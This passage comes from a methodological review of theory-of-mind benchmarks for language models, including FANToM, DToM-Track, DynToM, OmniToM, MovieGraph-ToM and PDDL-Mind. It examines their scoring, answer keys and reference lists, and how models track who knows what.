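But inconsistency explains only some of the errors. *ABACUS* (2026) includes a smaller FANToM test of the reasoning model Kimi K3, in which each set has six questions about the same person, two each on information access, answerability and belief. The model got both questions right in 50% of sets for information access, 52% for answerability and 70% for belief. If errors of the three types were unrelated, it would have got all six right in only about 18% of sets, but it did so in 35%. Its errors tended to fall in the same sets, as they would if it had misread who knew what in some conversations and answered several questions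 from that misreading.

A single pass rate does not distinguish between crediting a character with too much knowledge and crediting one with too little, and Frei's examples include both errors. In one conversation, Nathaniel joins after Josue has described how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing what Josue had said. Lei and colleagues noticed the same kind of error when somebody arrives in time for only the "tail end" of a discussion. Other replies were too cautious. GPT-5.5 did not accept that Cash had learned something about another speaker without explicit confirmation, although he had been there to hear it.

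### Collin, Nina and Elena

In another of Frei's cases, the answer key is doubtful. Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. According to the key, he thinks she doesn't know about it, because she was not there when he explained it. The model replied that he thinks she knows, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

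The model's answer is at least as reasonable as the official one. If Collin mistakes the woman in front of him for Elena, he believes that this woman has heard about the tradition, but he may also believe that Nina, who he thinks is somewhere else, has not. The correct answer then depends on whether "Nina" in the question means the woman he is talking to or the person he knows by that name. If he only said the wrong name, the official answer is right. The conversation doesn't show whether he mistook her for Elena or misspoke.

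The confusion probably comes from how Kim and colleagues generated the conversations. Their instructions to the language model described each new arrival as someone returning. In one published sample, Hazel leaves to look after her pet, and then Alec arrives and says "Hey, I'm back!" although he has not appeared earlier in the passage. A model writing Collin's next line could easily have assumed that the person returning was the one who had just left.

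Other items depend on assumptions that a reader might reject. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), which adds labels to FANToM for who perceives what, assumes that a character takes in every utterance between joining and leaving, much as the kitchen story assumed that everyone present was watching. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) points out that the wording of some questions implies that a person has a belief about something when the official answer is that the person has none. FANToM also treats everything the characters say as true, so its answer key doesn't allow for a character lying about, for example, how he deals with a problem.

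Kim and colleagues paid workers to check the multiple-choice belief answers, and removed about 8.6% of the question sets as a result. Any doubtful items that remain matter more under all-or-nothing scoring, because one disputed answer fails the whole set. In a reply to a reader, Frei suggested that tests of this kind may need to assess the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Here, a simpler remedy would be to ask first who Collin thinks has just come in, and then mark the next answer based on that reply.

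### Recovering a belief that someone has given up

A FANToM question concerns what someone knows or believes at one moment. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, wanted to know whether models can also recover a belief that a person used to hold. In an example from their test, DToM-Track, Alex wants to book a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, knows that it requires 24 hours' notice, and Alex learns this partway through the conversation. The model then has to choose from four options in answer to questions such as these:

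- What did Alex believe about reservations before the update?
- What does Alex believe now?
- At which turn did Alex's belief change, if it did?

To create the conversations, Nguyen and colleagues had two copies of a language model play the two roles. Before each remark, the speaker wrote down a thought that the other could not see. The researchers planned every change of mind in advance, so they knew when each one should happen. They produced 5,794 questions, including standard ones about false beliefs, and tested six models.

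| Question | Average of six models | Llama 3.3-70B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the update | 27.7% | 40.9% | 12.1% |
| Belief after the update | 63.9% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| When the belief changed | 67.5% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| False belief | 44.7% | 59.2% | 35.6% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the average for earlier beliefs is barely better than chance. Every model did worse on earlier beliefs than on current ones. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to two effects in human memory: recency, in which the latest information has too much influence, and interference, in which new information makes older information harder to retrieve. Llama 3.1-8B's score of 12.1% supports this interpretation. A model that had merely lost track of the earlier belief would guess and get about 25%, so Llama favored a wrong option, most likely the updated belief.

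A model can pass the Sally-Anne test by always naming the first location. Here, a model that takes the opposite shortcut and always gives the latest belief passes the question about the present but fails the one about the past. Asking both questions about the same conversation therefore exposes either shortcut.

The method also differs from questioning the model after each event in a story, because here the model has already read what happened next. A wrong answer may mean that the model never worked out the earlier belief, or that it did but the update displaced it. Cutting the conversation just before the update and asking again would help separate these explanations.

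Several features of the test make the gap hard to interpret. The language model playing Alex had instructions to signal each change of mind with a phrase such as "Actually" or "Wait". This makes the new belief stand out more than the old one, and a model might find the turning point by looking for such phrases. Fewer than a fifth of the questions are about beliefs. The rest are about intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, so the result describes mental states in general. Nguyen and colleagues used language models to check the questions and have not yet tested people. The tested models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we don't know whether current ones have the same difficulty.

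### Five scenes in one relationship

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed characters over a longer period in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*. Their test, DynToM, has 1,100 pairs of characters, each of which meets in five connected scenes. In one pair, Angela worries about her friend Kevin, who is unhappy at work. By their next meeting things have got worse, and she suggests vocational training.

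Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo plan the main character's belief, emotion, intention and action in each scene before it wrote the dialogue. Four people then rated the plans and scenes, and the researchers discarded those with low ratings. Each pair comes with 71 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 78,100. Some questions are about a single scene, and others ask whether a state changed from one scene to the next, what caused the change, or how the state developed over all five.

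Ten graduate students answered questions about 30% of the pairs and got 77.7% right. GPT-4o got 64.0%, and the average for ten models was 33.0%. GPT-4o was nearly as good as people at identifying a belief within one scene (80.9% against 83.8%), but much worse than people on questions about how beliefs change or affect other states (44.5% against 77.6%). GPT-4o is now an old model, so the contrast between the two kinds of question is more informative than the scores.

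The answer key may explain some of people's errors. One question asks how Angela's emotion changes between the first two scenes. The correct option is that she goes from concern to "growing concern and worried", but someone could defend the option that her emotion does not change, since she is concerned in both scenes. As with Collin and Nina, the official answer depends on how the writers chose to describe the character's state.

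### What length adds

A longer conversation can be harder simply because it contains more text. FANToM has a short version, with only the part of each conversation around one person's absence, and a full version that includes the other topics. GPT-4's ALL score fell from 12.3% on the short version to 4.5% on the full one. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to find the relevant passage, which depends more on searching the text than on understanding beliefs.

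Extra updates, by contrast, make a correct final answer weaker evidence that the model followed the whole sequence. Suppose a character's belief changes ten times, each time to something new, and a model registers each change 90% of the time and otherwise keeps the previous value. It will be right about the final belief 90% of the time, however many changes came before, because only the last one matters. But its chance of being right after every change is only about 35%, for the same reason that scores on full traces fall with length.

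Later events may also interfere with a model's answers about earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues extended some of their stories to seven scenes, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the change from the third scene to the fourth was only 26%. It rose to 47% when they removed everything after the fourth scene, although the information needed for the answer stayed the same. However, removing the later scenes also put the relevant change at the end of the text, where models often find information more easily, so the gain could come from less interference, a better position or both.

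Finally, errors have more chances to cancel out in longer conversations. If a model is wrong about what Angela believes in two scenes, it can still be right that her belief changed between them. Xiao and colleagues looked for such cases by grouping each question about a change with the questions about the states it depends on. For changes of belief, GPT-4o answered every question correctly in 13% of groups. In another 16%, it was right about the change but wrong about at least one of the underlying states, so more than half of its correct answers about changes came with such a mistake.

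That proportion should be read with some caution. GPT-4o identified single beliefs correctly 80.9% of the time, so it should have been right about both beliefs in at least 62% of pairs, but it answered all the underlying questions correctly in 26% of groups. The groups must have included more than two questions of average difficulty, or come from an unusually hard sample. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses among the options. Scoring only the question about the change would still have counted all of these answers as successes.

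A researcher could separate these effects by first varying the number of updates in conversations of the same length, then adding unrelated talk before or after a fixed set of updates. FANToM's short and full versions do part of this, because the full version adds other topics around the same missed information.

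## Scoring the full set of beliefs in a story

Linked questions about one story can reveal mistakes that a single correct answer hides, but the researcher still chooses which beliefs to ask about. In some studies, the model instead writes out who perceived what, or what every character believes, and the researchers compare this with a reference list. This comparison has revealed errors that the usual questions don't. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because a model can lose marks for not mentioning something it could have worked out, and because other models often write the reference list and do the marking.

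### From perceiving an event to forming a belief

To follow a false-belief story, a reader must work out what each character perceived and then what they believe as a result. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Chani Jung and colleagues tested these steps separately, using stories from ToMi and conversations from FANToM. First, they asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to name everyone who perceived each story event or conversational remark. Then they gave the models the correct names and asked the usual belief questions.

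On average, the models named the right people for 78.1% of the sentences in ToMi and 92.6% of the remarks in FANToM. But some models still got the resulting beliefs wrong when given the correct names. The table shows four models' results on ToMi, first with the whole story and then with only the parts the character had perceived.

| | False beliefs, whole story | False beliefs, perceived parts only | True beliefs, whole story | True beliefs, perceived parts only |
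|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.3% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 99.3% | 85.4% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.4% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 32.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 67.7% |

Jung and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble with what psychologists call inhibitory control, in this case ignoring information the character lacked. This fits the results on false beliefs. However, removing the parts of the story the character didn't see also does the second step for the model, because the object's new location is no longer there to choose. Poor inhibition also doesn't explain why most of the models got worse on true beliefs.

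On FANToM, the difference in scoring exaggerates the gap between naming who perceived each remark and answering questions about false beliefs. GPT-4o passed only 0.6% of the false-belief sets when it had the correct names, but passing a set required answering every question in it correctly. In contrast, a mistake about one remark barely lowers the score for naming perceivers.

### OmniToM's two stages

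Bawatneh and colleagues released OmniToM in May 2026 to test a much wider range of beliefs. In their illustration, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers "box" when asked where Bob will look, but is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob missed the move, so he should think Alice also believes the ball is in the box.

OmniToM uses 895 short stories from ToMBench, an earlier collection. Only 97 are false-belief stories. The rest involve hints, persuasion, faux pas, ambiguous behaviour, jokes and other non-literal remarks, or vague quantities such as "almost a third". The reference lists contain 22,343 statements, about 25 per story. Roughly a third of these are facts about the story, 57% are first-order beliefs, and 10% are second- or third-order beliefs.

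In the extraction stage, the model reads a story and lists its facts, its characters, what each character believes, and what each believes about the others' beliefs. In the labelling stage, it receives the reference statements and labels each one on seven dimensions. The table's last column gives the labels for Bob's belief that "the object is in the box" in a similar story, where Alice moves the object to a safe after he leaves.

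| Dimension | What it records | Possible labels | Bob's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | How many attributions are nested | 0 (a fact) to 3 | 1 |
| Truth status | Whether the story supports the statement | True, false, unknown | False |
| Knowledge access | How widely the characters share it | Private, shared, public | Private |
| Representation | Whether the story states it or the reader infers it | Explicit, implicit | Implicit |
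| Content type | What it is about | Eight, including location, emotion and intention | Location |
| Mental source | How the character came to believe it | Seven, including perception, testimony and inference | Perception |
| Context | Any special circumstances | Deceptive, temporal (outdated or remembered), counterfactual, neutral | Temporal |

The labelling score is the percentage of correct labels. The extraction score is an F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision (P) is the share of the model's statements that match something in the reference list, and recall (R) is the share of reference statements that the model's list covers:

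F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one example, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office, but her colleague Xiao Li occupies it. A model lists six statements that all match the reference, so precision is 100%. Together they cover five of the six reference statements, omitting that the two are colleagues. Recall is therefore 5/6, or 83.3%, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.833 / 1.833, or 90.9%. Adding many unmatched statements would lower F1. If a model wrote thirty statements and only six matched, one for each reference statement, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would be 20% and its F1 33%.

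### Where the models lost marks

Bawatneh and colleagues gave ten models step-by-step instructions but no examples. Gemini-2.5 Pro had the best extraction score, 61.63%, and Gemini-2.5 Flash had the best labelling score, 85.95%. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives their accuracy on ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories.

| | Extraction, all statements (F1) | Extraction, facts (F1) | Extraction, first-order beliefs (F1) | Labelling | Final answers |
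|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 61.6% | 78.5% | 52.9% | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 58.0% | 81.1% | 48.0% | 78.5% | 54.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 80.8% | 51.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 53.5% | 78.8% | 42.0% | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 47.1% | 57.4% | 46.0% | 79.6% | 71.3% |

All of these models, which are now old, extracted facts better than first-order beliefs. In the labelling stage, knowledge access was among the weakest dimensions, with scores from 56% to 75%. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggle to work out which character has which information.

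Part of the weakness on knowledge access may come from the labels, because a model could correctly track who saw what and still choose the wrong label. In one published example about three good friends, Xiaolin's belief that they are friends is labeled "private", but Xiaoyu's identical belief is labeled "public". In the story about the safe, Alice and Bob both start out believing that the object is in the box, and this belief is labeled public for Alice but private for Bob. Under the rules, a belief counts as private if it is "internal or unshared", even when the event behind it was public, which could apply to almost any belief.

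Examples of the expected labels seem to help. On a smaller set of 21 stories, four models' overall labelling accuracy rose from 81–89% to 91–94% when they received fuller instructions and two examples. At least some of their errors were therefore about how to use the labels rather than what the characters knew.

About 92% of the labels in the context dimension are "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would score 91.5%. The best model scored only 93.0%. Llama-3.3 70B scored 91.7% without correctly labelling a single "temporal" belief, the kind a false-belief story depends on. Gemini-2.5 Pro recognised 71.5% of temporal beliefs, more than any other model, but its overall context score was 87.1%, lower than that program's. Bawatneh and colleagues also report averages that give every label equal weight, which are more informative here.

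### Correct answers alongside incorrect lists

Gemma-3 27B came second of nine models on extraction but last on final answers. On the false-belief stories, it had the highest extraction score (72.4%) but answered only 59.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.4% for Gemini-2.5 Pro. Bawatneh and colleagues take the different rankings as a sign that the two methods measure different aspects of performance. But most of the disagreement comes from Gemma. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.40 for all nine models and 0.81 without Gemma.

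Individual stories show more clearly what each method misses. In one, Xiao Gang moves a shirt from a box to a drawer after Zhang Wei has left. Llama-3.3 70B answered all six questions correctly, including that Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look in the box. But when asked to list the beliefs, it wrote that Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei knows about the move. If he thought that, he would expect Zhang Wei to look in the drawer.

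The contradiction shows that the model is inconsistent, but not which reply better reflects how it understood the story. The researchers asked for the list and the answers separately, and warn against treating the list as a record of the reasoning behind an answer. Some mistakes may arise only when the model writes the list. In another story, Bohan sees Xiuya's enormous dog and says that she has an elephant, not a dog. Gemini-2.5 Pro correctly answered that he was joking, but listed him as believing that Xiuya has a dog, that she has an elephant, and that she does not have a dog. The model probably copied his remark into the list.

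A list of beliefs is most useful when it contains the same mistake as a wrong answer. In a story like the one about the shirt, Llama-3.1 8B predicted that a character would look for an object in the place it was moved to after he left, and also listed him as believing that the move had happened. The model probably misjudged who had access to the information, which the wrong answer alone would not show.

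### How reliable the reference lists are

People wrote complete reference lists for only 21 stories, three of each type. Two experts drew up lists separately and then reconciled them, and 360 of the 430 statements they reviewed (83.7%) needed no comment or correction. The researchers used these lists to choose a model to write the reference lists for all 895 stories in the test. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best, with an extraction score of 72.88% and a labelling score of 94.42%. Nobody separately audited the finished lists by hand.

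F1 stays the same if the two lists swap roles, so the experts' lists would score only about 73% if we marked them against Claude's. The top extraction score, Gemini-2.5 Pro's 61.63%, is therefore much closer to what a careful person would get than it first appears, although 21 stories are too few for a precise comparison.

Three annotators all agreed on 92.4% of the labels that people checked, but Mistral-Small had already suggested a label in every case. People who start from the same suggestion tend to agree more often than they would on their own.

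A model also does the marking, because two statements can mean the same thing in different words. This takes judgement even in the office example, where "Xiao Li might vacate the office if persuaded" counts as a match for "Xiao Li may swap offices if Xiao Hong persuades him". GPT-5 agreed with people on 87.8% of these matching decisions. It scored the lists somewhat higher than people did, with an average F1 of 64.5% compared with 58.2%.

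Bawatneh and colleagues tested how much these choices matter:

| Change | Effect on extraction scores | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large writes the reference lists instead of Claude | Up by 1.6 to 7.1 points | Gemma-3 27B overtakes Gemini-2.5 Pro, and one other neighbouring pair swaps |
| Llama-3.3 70B judges the matches instead of GPT-5 | Up by 14.3 to 18.8 points | One neighbouring pair swaps |

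The test can separate strong models from weak ones, but its percentages mean little on their own, and small differences between models may depend on the reference list or the judge. Some evidence suggests that Claude's lists did not distort the results badly. Four models also took the extraction test on the 21 stories with human-written lists, using the same basic instructions, and each scored within about six points of its result on the full test.

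### Missing beliefs and unstated ones

Mistral-Large listed only 8,785 statements for the whole test, compared with 22,343 in the reference lists. About 86% of them matched a reference statement, so its low score came mainly from omissions. Gemini-2.5 Flash listed 24,258 statements, but 45% of them matched no reference statement. Despite these different errors, the two models' F1 scores differ by only about two points.

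An omission is weak evidence that a model failed to work something out. The model in the office example left out that Xiao Hong and Xiao Li are colleagues, which hardly suggests that it misunderstood the story. Even a person who understood the story perfectly might not write down 25 statements. In support of this view, adding detailed criteria and two examples to the instructions raised the extraction scores of four models by 13 to 22 points on the 21 stories. The examples may have improved the models' reasoning, but they also showed how much to write and which beliefs to include.

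A researcher could follow up each missing statement with a direct question, mixed with questions about false statements so that a model could not score well by always agreeing. A correct reply would show that the model can work out the belief, but not that it had done so before being asked. A wrong statement is better evidence of failure than a missing one, because the model has asserted something the story contradicts, so it makes sense to count the two kinds of error separately.

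### Beliefs after every utterance in a team dialogue

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, did count them separately, using recordings of real conversations. In the recordings, a searcher walks through a building looking for coloured boxes while a director elsewhere guides them over an audio link. The director's map contains errors, so the two can easily form different beliefs about where the searcher is or what is in a room.

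The study covers six dialogues with 1,142 utterances. After each utterance, a model updates a record of what the searcher and the director believe, what each thinks the other believes, their goals and commitments, and any belief they share. This produces a belief trace with an entry for every utterance, unlike OmniToM's lists. OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, a small Gemma model and two students worked from the transcripts. The reference trace came from two people who could also watch the searcher's head-camera video and see the director's map.

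A model then looked for four kinds of discrepancy between each trace and the reference. The totals below add up all six dialogues.

| Trace by | Contradictions | False beliefs | Unsupported beliefs | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 18 | 645 | 394 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 25 | 1,510 | 930 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 5 | 446 | 1 |
| Students | 958 | 3 | 233 | 383 |

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that models write plausible traces but often add unsupported beliefs, especially about locations or after hesitant speech. The students added far fewer, but they also had more contradictions than any model, so they did not do better on every measure. Anyone who cannot see the video will miss some things that neither speaker mentions, and the students' results help show how much of the problem comes from the missing video.

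The larger difficulty is that each model judged its own trace, while Claude judged the students'. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, 87.6% of the discrepancies o3-mini had reported were real, compared with 72.5% of those Claude had reported in its own trace and only 52.4% of those it had reported in the students'. The check didn't cover discrepancies the judges had missed, so the single omission Gemma reported could mean that it almost never left anything out or that it was bad at noticing omissions. Using the same judge for every trace would have made the comparison much clearer.

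The categories are also uncertain. The judge's instructions give "the searcher is at the cardboard box" and "the searcher is at room 1" as an example of a direct contradiction, although the box could be in room 1. In one dialogue, o3-mini wrote that the director's goal was to confirm features of the building to navigate accurately. This counted as unsupported because the reference trace did not include that goal, but the director had just asked whether there was a door straight ahead. The model's inference seems reasonable, and the people who wrote the reference may have left out something obvious, as models also do.

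The video shows where the searcher was and what was in the camera's view, but not what either person believed. Two annotators had to infer the beliefs, and they discussed their disagreements to produce a single trace. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz report 100% agreement after that discussion, which doesn't measure how often two annotators would have agreed independently.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

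Asking for an open-ended explanation is another way to examine the steps behind an answer. *MovieGraph-ToM* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contains about 65,000 questions built from 30 films. For each question, a model gets part of the script and up to five frames from the film. Some questions are multiple choice, while others ask the model to explain things in its own words, such as why a character believed something.

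Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.4% of the single-choice questions right, but its average score on open-ended questions was 0.674 out of 1. No model's average reached 0.7, the level at which an open-ended answer counted as correct. Wei and colleagues describe this as a divide between recognising a correct answer and producing one, and argue that models often cannot explain the answers they choose.

The scoring makes that conclusion doubtful. A judge model's rating provides 70% of the open-ended score, and word overlap with a reference answer provides the other 30%. An explanation that the judge rated at 0.9 but that scored 0.2 for overlap would total 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and would fail. The two figures being compared also come from different questions, and one is a percentage correct while the other is an average rating. A better test would ask models to explain the answers they had just chosen,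 and have people mark the explanations.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the first draft of the map of each film's events and characters' mental states that the reference answers are based on. Other models checked the draft, and disputed entries went to a human expert or a specially trained judge model. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall. It may have been the strongest model tested, but a model's answers are also more likely to match a reference it helped write.

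### What a simulator gains and loses

A program that calculates beliefs from the events of a story, as in the kitchen example, avoids many of these problems. An answer such as "drawer" can be checked by exact match, without anyone's judgment, and each belief is tied to a particular point in the story. OmniToM's list for Alice, by contrast, contains both "the object is in the box" and "the object is in the safe", and labels both true. The "temporal" label marks the first as past but doesn't identify the event that ended it.

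When a program gets labels wrong, its mistakes tend to follow a pattern. Jung and colleagues used a program to record who perceived each sentence in ToMi. When they checked 50 of its outputs, they found that it treated everyone in the room as perceiving sentences such as "Ella likes the suit", although Ella had not told anyone. They could then correct the labels for every such sentence in the data. Mistakes in lists written by a model or a person are less regular, so finding one is less helpful for finding the rest.

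The main drawback is that a program can represent only some kinds of belief. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) points out that computing the states of a story fixes the meaning of every term in advance, while many words for mental states describe degrees that depend on context. A simulator can record whether Angela is concerned about Kevin, but it would need an arbitrary threshold to decide when her concern becomes "growing concern".

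Hints pose a similar problem. In one OmniToM story, Rebecca's birthday is coming up, and she tells her father, "I like animals, especially dogs." Most readers would conclude that she wants a dog. A program could record that her father heard the remark, but it would need another rule to decide that he took it as a hint. The reference list marks the truth of that belief as unknown, as it does for 17% of its statements.

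OmniToM's false-belief stories involve little more than objects, containers and people leaving, so a simulator could calculate who knows where each object is. Comparing its results with Claude's lists for those 97 stories would be an easy way to check part of the reference that no person has audited.

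## Giving models a correct record of events to find where they fail

A model can give a wrong answer about a character's belief because it misread an event, got wrong who saw it, or got both right and then reasoned badly. Researchers can separate these causes by having a program do one part of the work and the model do the rest. If accuracy then rises sharply, many of the model's errors came from the part the program now does.

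Suppose a model has to record the events of a story and then infer a character's belief from that record. It records 80% of stories correctly, and it draws the right conclusion from 90% of correct records. If every faulty record led to a wrong answer, the model would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Giving it a correct record of every story would raise its score to 90%, recovering 18 of the 28 percentage points it lost. The other 10 would be failures of inference.

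This reasoning assumes that following the events can be separated from inferring beliefs from them. If the record already contains some of the inference, the model will look better at inference than it is. A list may also be easier to use than a story, which could raise the score of a model that had already followed the events correctly. An average gain also hides any answers that were right without the record but wrong with it.

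### Three forerunners

SymbolicToM, introduced in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, keeps a separate graph of the world for each character's beliefs, and for what each character thinks another believes. It updates a graph only if the characters concerned witness the event. The model then answers a plain question, such as "Where is the celery?", using the sentences from which the relevant graph was built. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on ToMi's second-order false-belief questions by 78 points. In SimToM, which Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *Think Twice*, the model removes everything the character doesn't know from the story, then answers from what is left. GPT-3.5 scored 81% on ToMi's false-belief questions when it did the removing itself and 96% when people did it. In *TimeToM*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) numbered the events and listed which ones each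 character perceived. To find out what John thinks Bob believes, the model works out what Bob would believe from the events that both men perceived. This method raised GPT-4's score on ToMi's second-order questions from 65.5% to 94.5%.

Researchers still use these methods for comparison, but sometimes modify them. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the model itself writes the record for SymbolicToM, so a gain no longer shows which part of the task the model had been failing.

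### PDDL-Mind

Yi, Zhu and colleagues added a stricter check in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. Their system, PDDL-Mind, uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which programmers specify what each action requires and what it changes. They wrote the rules for seven actions in advance, including these four:

| Action | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
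| Move to another room | The person is in the first room | The person has now seen the visible objects in the new room |
| Open a container | The person is in the same room as the container | The container is open, and the person has seen everything in it |
| Pick up an object | The person is where the object is and is not already holding it | The person is holding the object and has seen it |
| Say something | Nothing | Everyone present has heard it |

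PDDL-Mind calls a language model three times. In the first call, the model lists the people, places and objects, and where everything is at the start. In the second, it turns the story into a sequence of actions. A program runs the actions in order, rejects any that break the rules, and after every step records what each person has seen and heard. In the third call, the model answers the question from that record.

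In one question from MMToM-QA, a test about people looking for things in an apartment, Karen opens and closes the fridge, then does the same with a microwave containing salmon, a condiment bottle and a bag of chips. The model has to choose whether she was more likely to have been trying to get chips or a remote control. Since she saw the chips and left them, the answer is the remote control. The model's explanation included the fact that she hadn't taken the chips, but it still chose them because she hadn't looked anywhere that suggested a remote control. The mistake was in the model's inference, since the record of events was correct.

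Verification raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMToM-QA from 77.4% to 88.3%, eliminating almost half of its errors. Yi and colleagues also used FANToM and MuMA-ToM, in which several people interact. Across the three tests, parsing the stories into actions brought GPT-4o's scores close to those of more elaborate systems that make many calls to a model. Adding verification brought its scores close to those of humans.

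On FANToM, GPT-4o scores 80.0% with verified records in the study's main comparison, but 78.5% in a second comparison, between different models. The second comparison lists 80.0% as Kimi-K2's score, so the first figure for GPT-4o may be a copying error. The study also describes the FANToM average in two ways. One covers questions about belief, answerability and information access, while the other leaves out belief, which would give GPT-4o about 74.8%. All of these figures are averages over single questions, so they can't be compared with the share of complete sets that GPT-5.5 passed.

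PDDL-Mind also outperformed step-by-step prompting with Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The weaker models made more parsing errors, and the stronger ones had less room to improve. On MuMA-ToM's belief questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95% with PDDL-Mind, but slightly higher with a method that doesn't use a program to check the states. A strong enough model can apparently track events in stories like these by itself, and today's best models are stronger than the three Yi and colleagues tested.

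Even a verified record can be wrong, because the program checks only whether an action is possible, not whether it happened. In one story, David walks up to a kitchen cabinet. The model wrote that he moved from the kitchen to the cabinet, as if the cabinet were another room, and the program accepted this. An omission could be harder to catch. If the model overlooks someone's departure from a conversation, the record breaks no rule, and the program keeps recording that this person hears everything.

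### Whether keeping track of who saw what is theory of mind

Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mostly measure parsing and state tracking, and that the models lack "bookkeeping rather than inference". But their record goes beyond state tracking, because it lists what each person has seen and heard (information access) as well as where people and objects are.

In FANToM, a record of who heard what gives most of the answer. Kailey is absent when Linda mentions her dog's breed, so the program adds the remark to the lists of everyone present but not to Kailey's. A model asked whether Kailey knows the breed only needs to check her list. A high score with this record shows that the model can read the list, but it is very little evidence that the model could have worked out for itself what Kailey knows.

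Many psychologists would count working out who has seen or heard what as part of theory of mind. A widely used classification, Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS), has seven categories, which *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts and non-literal communication. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), the knowledge category includes understanding how people come to know things by perceiving them. PDDL-Mind does this part of the reasoning for the model by giving it "seen" and "heard" lists.

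How easily we can program a task doesn't determine whether it belongs to theory of mind, so a task isn't too mechanical to count just because a short program can do it. Programs can also calculate nested beliefs, as Dissing and Bolander's robot does, but a question about what Mary thinks John thinks is still about belief.

Models also appear to track objects more easily than they track what people know. In the AnaToM stories, GPT-4o-mini almost always knew where the object was but often gave the wrong answer about a character's belief. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested state tracking on its own with three tasks. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could do it, especially when they reasoned step by step, whereas older models began well but often failed after a certain number of steps. An apartment with dozens of objects may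 be harder to follow than these tasks. Still, losing track of objects probably doesn't explain most of GPT-4o's errors, particularly in FANToM, where only the people move.

In a further experiment, researchers could measure how much each kind of information helps by first giving the model a verified record of locations only, then adding the lists of what each person has seen and heard. If the locations produced most of the gain, that would support Yi and colleagues. If the lists did, the difficulty would be working out who knows what.

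The errors that remained after verification also show that inference still matters. The researchers inspected 40 of them, and 27 were failures to reason about beliefs or counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had been different). Karen's case requires counterfactual reasoning because a reader has to consider what she would have done if she had wanted the chips. If the same share applied to all the errors on MMToM-QA, the model would still fail in this way on about 8% of questions. That is small compared with GPT-4o's error rate without help, but it probably understates the model's trouble with beliefs because the record had already established what each person knew.

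The researchers contributed to the result by writing the rules. When the model had to work out for itself what each action changes, it was unreliable. Bolander had made a similar point about the Sally-Anne story, where the person who wrote the event model supplied part of the right answer. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from how well their rules suit these tests. Whatever we call the missing ability, they are right that researchers who want to test inference should look for questions that models still get wrong when they have a correct record.

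### HOPTRACE

You and colleagues divided the work the other way round. In HOPTRACE, the language model writes the record and a program draws the conclusion.

The model reads the story once and writes an entry for each event that affects a belief. Each entry records the new information, such as the object's location, and whose own belief changed. It also records who knew which others had observed the event. The model groups people who saw the event together and separately lists anyone who watched them unnoticed. It can also note when people wrongly assume that someone else saw the event.

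For the version of the kitchen story in which John secretly watches Mary's move through the window, the record would have two main entries:

| Event | Location | Who observed it | Whose own belief changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| John puts the chocolate away | drawer | John, Mary and Alice, together | All three |
| Mary moves the chocolate | table | Mary and Alice, together, with John watching unnoticed | All three |

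To find where Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is, the program first works out where Mary thinks it is. It searches backwards from the end of the story for the latest entry that changed her belief, and finds the move. Then it searches from the end again for the latest entry that Mary knows about and thinks John knows about too. The move does not qualify, because Mary doesn't know that John was watching, so the program continues back to the first entry and answers "drawer". If the question is where John thinks Mary thinks the chocolate is, the answer is "table", because John knows that Mary saw the move.

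TimeToM would get the question about Mary wrong. Both she and John perceived the move, so the method would treat it as shared and answer "table". The correct answer depends on who knew that John was watching, and a list of who perceived each event doesn't include that.

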